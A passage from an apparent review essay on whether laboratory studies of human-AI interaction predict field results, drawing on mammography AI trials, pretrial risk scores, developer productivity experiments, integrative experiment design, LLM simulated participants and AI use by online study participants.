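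However, an employer who wants to identify weak readers needs the individual scores. The correlation between a radiologist's sensitivity in the test and in their own practice was 0.46 on the harder sets with 15 cancers, but close to zero on sets with 30 cancers. A set with more cancers should measure each person's sensitivity more precisely, so noise in the test scores is unlikely to explain the drop. It may have happened because people read differently when disease is common.

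### Why people miss more of what is rare

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the disease is present. Soh and colleagues report a prevalence of about 7 cancers per 1,000 women in screening, while their test sets contained up to 20 in 200, a rate about 14 times as high. Researchers enrich test sets because a set with 20 cancers at the screening rate would need nearly 3,000 mammograms.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

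Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect among radiologists, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, in which half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

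A rational radiologist would accept some of these misses. Suppose a faint shadow is five times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it. The shadow raises the probability of cancer to 36 percent in a test set where 10 percent of women have cancer, but to only 3.4 percent in screening, where 0.7 percent have it. A radiologist who recalls every woman whose probability is above 5 percent should therefore recall a woman with this shadow in the test but not in the clinic. People may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, which would be harder to defend.

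Readers seem to recall more cases in the laboratory than in the clinic. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers with no limit on recalls recalled between 18.5 and 34 percent of cases, although Australian clinical practice aims for about 10 percent at a first screening. They may have expected more disease in a laboratory study. They also knew that nobody would actually be recalled, and they had no earlier images or clinical history, so prevalence may explain only part of the difference.

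### From early computer aids to the Swedish trial

Early computer-aided detection programs marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. In 2000, Warren Burhenne and colleagues ran one on the earlier mammograms of women who later received a cancer diagnosis. A review panel judged that in 115 cases the woman should have been called back at the time. The program marked the cancer in 89 of those cases, or 77 percent.

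That test measured what the program could point out but did not show how radiologists would respond. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed American clinics, some of which adopted such a program. After adoption, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms read with and without these programs. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with them and 87.3 percent without, and specificity was almost identical.

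Prevalence may be part of the explanation. If a program flags 90 percent of women with cancer and 10 percent of women without it, 90 percent of its warnings are right in a test set where half of the women have cancer. Among 1,000 women in screening, the same program would give about 6 correct warnings and 99 false ones. A radiologist who gets used to dismissing false warnings may also dismiss a correct one, and one who takes every warning seriously will order many needless tests.

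The newest large field result is much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

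These figures imply that the AI group found about 29 percent more cancers at screening. That would have raised sensitivity to about 78 percent even if just as many cancers had appeared between screenings. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, and sensitivity doesn't measure how many of the additional cancers would ever have become dangerous.

The trial doesn't show why modern AI succeeded where the early programs disappointed, because the algorithm was better and was also used differently. It sorted the mammograms so that two radiologists read the riskiest and one read the rest. The chest radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, who gained nothing on average from seeing an AI's predictions, didn't divide the work this way. The Swedish researchers tested a way of organising screening among the people clinics would screen, and at the prevalence of cancer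 clinics would encounter.

### Risk scores online and in court

When someone is arrested, a judge may decide whether to release them before trial and on what conditions. Some courts give judges a risk score, which uses the person's record to estimate how likely they are to miss a court date or be arrested again.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied pretrial risk scores with several hundred Mechanical Turk workers, who read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone. The score also pulled their estimates upward more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones.

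The Dane County trial, whose design Raji and Liu criticise, tested a related question in a real court. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2025) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that decisions based on the score alone would generally have been worse than the judge's. Following the score more closely would have made decisions worse in court, although it would have helped participants in the online experiment.

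| | Online experiment | Court trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Hundreds of online workers | One judge |
| Task | Estimate a defendant's risk | Set the conditions of release |
| Information | A short written profile | The case as it came before the court |
| Risk score | A model that the researchers trained | The Public Safety Assessment, a score used by courts |
| Outcome measured | Accuracy of the estimate | Errors in the decision, given what people did or would have done if released |

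Any difference listed in the table could explain why the results differ. A judge knows more about a case than a five-line profile contains, so a score has less to add. The two scores were also different, and one may have been better. An experiment that gave judges the same profiles as online workers would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of information.

In online experiments, researchers can choose past defendants who were released, so they know what each one did, but in court nobody observes what a detained person would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by comparing randomly formed groups.

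Suppose each group has 100 people. Without the score, the judge releases 80, of whom 20 are arrested again. With it, the judge releases 78, of whom 17 are arrested again. Let $N$ be the number in each group who would be arrested again if everyone were released. $N$ is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

| | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
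| Released and arrested again | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Detained needlessly | $(100-N)-60$ | $(100-N)-61$ | −1 |
| Total errors | $60-N$ | $56-N$ | −4 |

The unknown number cancels, so the researchers can estimate how much the score changes the number of errors without knowing the total. The calculation assumes that the score affects arrests only through the judge's decision. It also gives needless detention the same weight as a new arrest, though a court might weigh them differently.

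The court trial's main weakness is that it covers only one judge. That judge may also have used the score differently because it appeared in only half of the cases. Imai and colleagues tested whether cases influenced one another but, as Wang and Baiocchi note, acknowledged that the test might lack the statistical power to detect this.

### An assigned program and people's own projects

Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 professional programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. A randomly chosen half could use GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for the others, a reduction of 55.8 percent. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes this as a 55.8 percent increase in productivity. That understates the gain, because finishing in 44 percent of the time means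 working about 2.3 times as fast.

Three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company then gave a random selection of 4,867 developers access to an AI assistant in their normal jobs. Completed tasks rose by 26 percent. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain was concentrated among junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. The average effect was in the same direction as in the laboratory, but much smaller.

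METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested people who the earlier results suggested would gain least from AI. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects. They listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers believed AI had sped them up.

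The tools in this trial were newer than the ones Peng and colleagues tested, so outdated AI can't explain why the result reversed. The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation. A new web server is written from scratch, while a change to a mature project has to fit thousands of lines of existing code, much of which the developer already knows and the AI doesn't. But the participants also differed, and the two studies can't show which difference mattered more.

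### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18 percent (interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent (interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). METR considers these estimates unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI.

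Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 percent said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI shortens six of them by 10 percent and four by 60 percent, an average of 30 percent. If the developer withholds two of those four from the study, the average among the submitted tasks is 22.5 percent. If the developer withholds all four, it is 10 percent. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the submitted tasks, so internal validity is intact, but the result no longer describes all the developer's work.

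Two other problems affect the comparison of task times with and without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers abandon the hardest tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Some also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

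TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, which supports METR's view that withholding tasks lowers the estimate. But the submitted tasks can't show how much AI would have helped with the withheld ones.

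Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they have other problems. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the value they produced with AI were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks that it speeds up but that matter little, such as building an elaborate display for their data.

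The survey probably overstates the gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and developers in the early-2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

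The newest estimate comes from METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, which avoids the refusal problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

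This figure compares two AI models, so it can't replace the estimates that compare working with AI to working without it. METR has also returned to assigning the task, as in the study by Peng and colleagues, so participants can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best, but the result depends on METR's choice of task. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) raises this objection to assigned tasks in general, since they don't show whether developers accomplish more in their actual work.

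### From code written to work finished

Even in real work, the effect of AI depends on where researchers measure it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. After companies adopted AI agents, which carry out longer tasks partly on their own, their engineers added 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests (batches of changes for colleagues to review).

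The companies did not resolve significantly more issues, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. A resolved issue usually means that working code has reached users. Reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so the extra code seems to have piled up in review. The companies were not randomly assigned, so this interpretation holds only if early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in similar ways over time.

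*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes research by Demirer and colleagues in which gains were smaller for projects and releases than for individual code changes. A controlled study in which each programmer works alone on one task can't detect a queue for review, because nobody else has to approve the work.

Differences in measurement make other comparisons difficult too. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures related to developers' productivity across the literature, but a typical study used only five. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some field experiments found no significant change in the number of accepted pull requests, while another found a significant rise. A laboratory result might therefore match one field experiment and contradict another.

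### What so few comparisons can support

Laboratory results carried over to the field best when the people, information and outcome stayed the same. Soh and colleagues changed little except the room and the share of cases with cancer, and radiologists' laboratory decisions matched their clinical ones nearly as closely as two laboratory readings matched each other. Results diverged more when experiments used online workers in place of judges, used a new program in place of a mature one, or measured lines of code instead of finished work. This pattern fits the theory of generalisation, but it rests on a handful of comparisons, and in most of them several things changed at once.

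Performance in the laboratory can be better or worse than in the field. Radiologists did worse in the laboratory in Gur and colleagues' study, but missed fewer cancers there in Evans and colleagues' study. Researchers therefore can't correct a laboratory figure by reducing it by a standard amount.

The comparisons were also not a random sample. People are more likely to remember and discuss a tool that did well in the laboratory and disappointed in practice than one that performed as expected. Tools that fail in the laboratory seldom reach the field, so almost nobody learns whether they would have worked there.

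Running field trials only on the tools that did best in the laboratory could lead to disappointing results even if laboratory studies were unbiased. Suppose researchers test 100 tools in small studies and try only the best ten in real work. Some of those ten will have done well partly by luck, which will not carry over to the field, so their results there will be worse on average. To measure the bias in laboratory studies, researchers would have to choose tools for field trials at random, including some that had done badly.

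## Many conditions, shared platforms and simulated participants

The online and court studies of risk scores differed in several ways at once, so nobody can tell which difference changed the result. Researchers who plan such differences in advance can separate their effects.

### Sampling a space of experiments

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, argue that behavioural scientists seldom do this. Each team usually tests one hypothesis and chooses the payoffs, instructions and session length as it sees fit. When two teams get conflicting results, they can't tell whether one of them is wrong or both are right under different conditions. The alternative that Almaatouq and colleagues propose is called integrative experiment design:

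1. List every feature that might matter, so that each possible experiment is a point in a space.
2. Run experiments at many of these points, chosen at random or by an algorithm that looks for the most informative ones.
3. Fit a model to the results and test it by predicting what will happen at points that nobody has tried.

For the cursor game, the features might be the seven adaptation rates, the two displays, the four combinations of one or two numbers per player, flat pay or a bonus, and whether participants know that the machine reacts to them. That makes $7\times2\times4\times2\times2=224$ possible experiments, which would take 4,480 people at 20 per experiment. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of experiments, so researchers usually have to run only a sample of them.

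Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) carried out all three steps in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. Their 7,100 participants played public-goods games that varied in 14 features, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. The games came in pairs that were identical except that players in one game could pay to reduce each other's earnings.

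This punishment raised contributions, but on average it lowered the groups' earnings, because punishing and being punished both cost money. The effect varied widely. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything. Among 20 pairs of games kept for testing, punishment lowered this score from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

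These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because chance is likely to have contributed to them. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings account for about 37 percent of the variation among the 20 results, and chance accounts for the rest.

The researchers then compared a statistical model, fitted to the earlier games, with human forecasters. On their measure, always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The model scored 0.53, while the average forecast of 53 academics scored 0.02 and that of 500 laypeople 0.05. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model. But with only 20 games to predict, the 95 percent interval for the model's advantage over the academics' average forecast just includes zero.

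### What the critics dispute

In *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024), Almaatouq and colleagues answered the commentaries published alongside their proposal. Baron had objected that many experiments aim to show that an effect exists, not that it is general. They replied that in human affairs almost any plausible cause has some effect somewhere, so showing that an effect exists adds little. That is true of many hypotheses in psychology, but less so of the third cursor experiment, because few people would have assumed that a machine could draw participants to its own optimum without modelling them.

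Other critics asked where the list of features would come from. Olsson and Galesic worried that a list drawn from past studies would inherit those studies' biases. Dubova, Musslick and colleagues warned that the method could be "prematurely exploitative", meaning that researchers would map familiar kinds of experiment in detail instead of inventing new ones. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that the list can change. For example, if experiments with identical features give systematically different results, researchers should look for a missing feature.

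This answers Olsson and Galesic better than it answers Dubova and colleagues. A list based on older experiments with scripted computer players would probably have left out the slope of a machine's response, and no inconsistency among those experiments would have led researchers to add it.

Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, in *Representative design*, prefer an older method from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which researchers sample situations as people encounter them. Almaatouq and colleagues agree that this suits some purposes, but point out that situations that don't exist yet can also matter, because designers may create them. That argument is especially strong for AI systems, which developers change every few months.

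The deepest disagreement is about what a theory is for. Several critics want theories to describe mechanisms. Almaatouq and colleagues would judge a theory mainly by how well it predicts experiments that nobody has run, even if it is too complicated to feel like an explanation. That standard suits a company that wants a forecast, but it doesn't solve the problem of identification, because two explanations can make the same predictions throughout the space of possible experiments.

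### Bounded reasoning in 2,416 games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, compared theories of how people reason about an opponent. They generated 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two options. About 4,900 people played 20 games each, making 93,460 choices. Participants got no feedback between games, so the data show how people play a game the first time they see it.

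The theories they tested assume that people think only a few steps ahead. In an invented example, option A pays you 10 if your opponent picks C and 2 if your opponent picks D, while option B always pays 5. Your opponent earns more from D whatever you choose. A level-1 player in your position treats C and D as equally likely and so chooses A, which would pay 6 on average. A level-2 player expects the opponent to pick D and chooses B, which is also the equilibrium choice.

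The models also allow for noise through $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula, so a level-1 player in this example would usually, but not always, pick A.

Zhu and colleagues scored each theory on a scale where random guessing gets 0 percent and a neural network trained on the choices gets 100 percent.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning, with noise and dislike of risk | 82% |
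| Level-2 reasoning, with noise that depends on the game | 96% |
| Depth of reasoning and noise both depend on the game | 97% |

Most of what the 82 percent model missed was therefore variation in noise. People chose less consistently in games that were harder to work out, such as those requiring more steps of reasoning or difficult trade-offs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the researchers' complexity index, although both correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24.

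The low score for equilibrium is compatible with the results of the cursor game, where participants ended up close to equilibrium. Participants in that game saw the effect of every movement and had up to 40 seconds to adjust, while Zhu and colleagues' participants made a single choice. Equilibrium can describe the behavior people settle into even if it predicts their first choices poorly.

If noise also depends on difficulty when people compare an AI's outputs, a program that learns from their choices could misestimate what they value. Suppose $A$ is worth 1 more than $B$ in two comparisons. People pick $A$ 95 percent of the time in the easy one, where $\beta=3$, and 73 percent of the time in the hard one, where $\beta=1$. A program with $\beta$ fixed at 3 would estimate the difference in the hard comparison at a third of its true size, because it would count the extra difficulty of choosing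 as a weaker preference.

### Repeating a study with a custom-built machine

Few results in this field have been tested by independent replication, and Collins doubts that many will be. A questionnaire study is easy to repeat, but repeating a study of human-AI interaction often means rebuilding a custom model and interface from a description that leaves out necessary details. Collins asked many authors for their data and materials. About 20 percent sent them within a day, and most never replied.

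Collins therefore expects companies to try published ideas and quietly drop those that don't work, rather than a wave of failed replications like the one in psychology, where a large project reproduced only 36 percent of the findings it tested. Dropping failed ideas would protect the companies' customers but do little for theory, because companies seldom publish such tests and a failed product doesn't show which assumption about people was wrong.

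Ju and Aral (2026) offer a technical remedy called Pairit. On this online platform, a single text file defines a whole experiment, including the pages participants see, how the software assigns them to conditions, which AI model they talk to, the model's instructions and when it speaks. Another laboratory can check the file and run the same study, or change one setting and run a variation. This would also make it easier to sample many conditions.

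Ju and Aral have used Pairit with 2,234 people who worked in pairs on advertisements and with 2,500 people in negotiations. These studies show that the platform works at scale, but they come from Ju, Aral and their collaborators, so they don't show that unconnected researchers can use it to repeat each other's work. Ju and Aral co-founded the company behind Pairit, and they describe its wider adoption as an open question. The file contains the AI model's name but not the model itself, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly if the company that runs the model withdraws it.

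In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) present software that uses a language model to turn a published study into a program that can run it. The software also flags whatever is missing, unclear or contradictory. Twelve researchers each rebuilt a study they knew, and together they had to review 98 flagged problems, about eight per study. The finished programs run on simulated participants, which are language models that answer in place of people. Liu and colleagues recommend simulated runs for finding mistakes and trying out designs, but say that these runs can't replace human evidence for claims about people.

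### Language models that predict people

Some simulated participants predict people well. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) began with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20. Each player receives that amount, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. Manning and Horton wrote instructions telling GPT-4o to reason to different depths, then found the mixture of instructions that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people.

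They tested this mixture on games it had not been fitted to. They defined 883,320 new games, some cooperative and some zero-sum, by combining features such as the range of choices and the size of the bonus. They drew 1,500 of these at random, and 4,500 people each played one. On average, the simulated participants gave people's actual choices 1.38 times the probability that equilibrium predictions did. The ratio was 1.48 against a standard model of limited reasoning and 1.54 against GPT-4o without special instructions, so the model's general knowledge was not enough by itself to predict people's choices as well.

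Equilibrium is an easy baseline to beat when predicting first choices, as Zhu and colleagues' results show. A noisy reasoning model fitted to human data would be a harder one. The strength of Manning and Horton's design is that they drew the test games at random, so the result applies to all 883,320 games and not only the 1,500 that people played. They say it guarantees nothing about games outside the larger set. Both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes software for such simulations.

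### Where models and people differ

Language models can also play differently from people in systematic ways. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used existing data from 411 people who had played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with exploitable habits. They had four language models play against the same programs. The strongest models won more often than people and could beat more complicated opponents.

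To find out why, the researchers used an AI system to search for short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The best programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both tracked how well each move had worked and predicted the opponent's moves. The program for Gemini kept a more detailed record of the opponent's habits and also took into account how well other moves would have worked. The researchers caution that a program that fits the choices may not match the process that produced them. But the difference in winning doesn't depend on that analysis, and it means a designer who tested an adaptive machine on such models could misjudge how well people would do against the machine.

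*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 studies of language models in strategic games and finds that the models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people. Teo argues that this gap is inherent, because models recall textbook solutions while people approximate them with limited mental effort.

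The evidence for a built-in gap between models and people is weak. By Teo's account, two of the studies had no human data, and most of the summaries don't give the size of the difference. The direction of the difference also varies. In the guessing game that Barak and Costa-Gomes studied, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 chose 50, much further from the equilibrium of 0 than the students' choices. Manning and Horton's results also show that instructions grounded in theory can narrow the gap. Models and people clearly differ, but how they differ depends on the model, its instructions and the game.

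### Simulated patients and real people

A medical study shows what can go wrong when developers rely on simulated users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having a medical problem that was described to them. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the problem and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use anything they would normally use at home.

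| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated users of the same models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People given a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do. They were worse at naming relevant conditions, with the control group's odds of naming one 1.76 times as high as theirs.

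The transcripts show two points at which information got lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary facts. People were then hardly better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34 percent of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 39 percent of those on people's final lists.

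Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models that were given the same descriptions and talked to the same assistants. These simulated users did better than people, and their results varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of assistant and medical problem, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. Their success at naming conditions in a given case had no detectable relationship to people's, so a developer who relied on them would not have learned which cases were dangerous.

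The data come from August to October 2024, and newer assistants may be better at asking for missing facts. People with real symptoms may also describe them differently from people who have read about them. Bean and colleagues tried only one way of simulating users, and a better simulation might have matched the human results more closely. But they could tell that this one failed only because they also had results from people.

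### Why simulation can't settle the question

To say that a simulation behaves like people in a given setting is to make a claim about people. Researchers can support that claim with human data from the setting, or from a random sample of a family of settings that includes it, as Manning and Horton did. A simulation's accuracy in 1,500 games is good evidence that it will be accurate in another game from the same set, but little evidence that it will accurately simulate someone describing a headache to a chatbot, because the games don't test what that person would leave out.

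Simulation is a particularly weak test of theory. Manning and Horton's simulated participants follow instructions based on a theory of limited reasoning, so if they reason to a limited depth, that shows that the model followed its instructions and isn't evidence that people reason the same way. Even without such instructions, a model may have been trained on descriptions of the theory or the original experiment.

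Simulations are more useful before an experiment than in place of one. Researchers can use them to find broken software and unclear instructions, or to choose which of the 224 cursor games to run first with people. If a simulation is wrong, researchers lose some time but can still use the human data to correct the error.

### When participants use AI themselves

Data from human participants can also be unreliable, because some online participants get AI to answer for them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero in which about a third of Prolific participants said they had used language models for open-ended questions. Their answers were more alike and more positive, which hid differences between groups.

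*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured the behaviour directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 completed studies. ChatGPT had contributed to answers in 1 percent of these studies, although 68 percent of the users had used it this way at least once. The 1 percent figure is compatible with the survey result because the survey counted people, not completed studies. People also used ChatGPT for more than writing. In about 53 percent of the affected studies, it had helped with choices, ratings or exact answers.

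The 1 percent figure may be too low, because most of these users also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see, or too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average participant. Five percent of the users were responsible for 64 percent of the affected studies.

If AI wrote 1 percent of the answers, most averages would barely change. AI-written answers matter more in studies of human-AI interaction, because the control group is supposed to work without AI. Suppose people get 60 percent of questions right alone and 80 percent with an AI. If 1 percent of the control group secretly uses an AI, the measured benefit is still 19.8 percentage points. If a third of the group does, it falls to about 13. A task such as the cursor game is safer, because a chatbot can't help participants move a cursor from moment to moment.

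Participants currently have little to lose by using AI. Among the affected submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 60 had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions visibly banned AI. The researchers running those studies paid for all 60. The low rate of affected submissions may not last. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can now complete whole surveys at very little cost, although their written answers still differ noticeably from people's.
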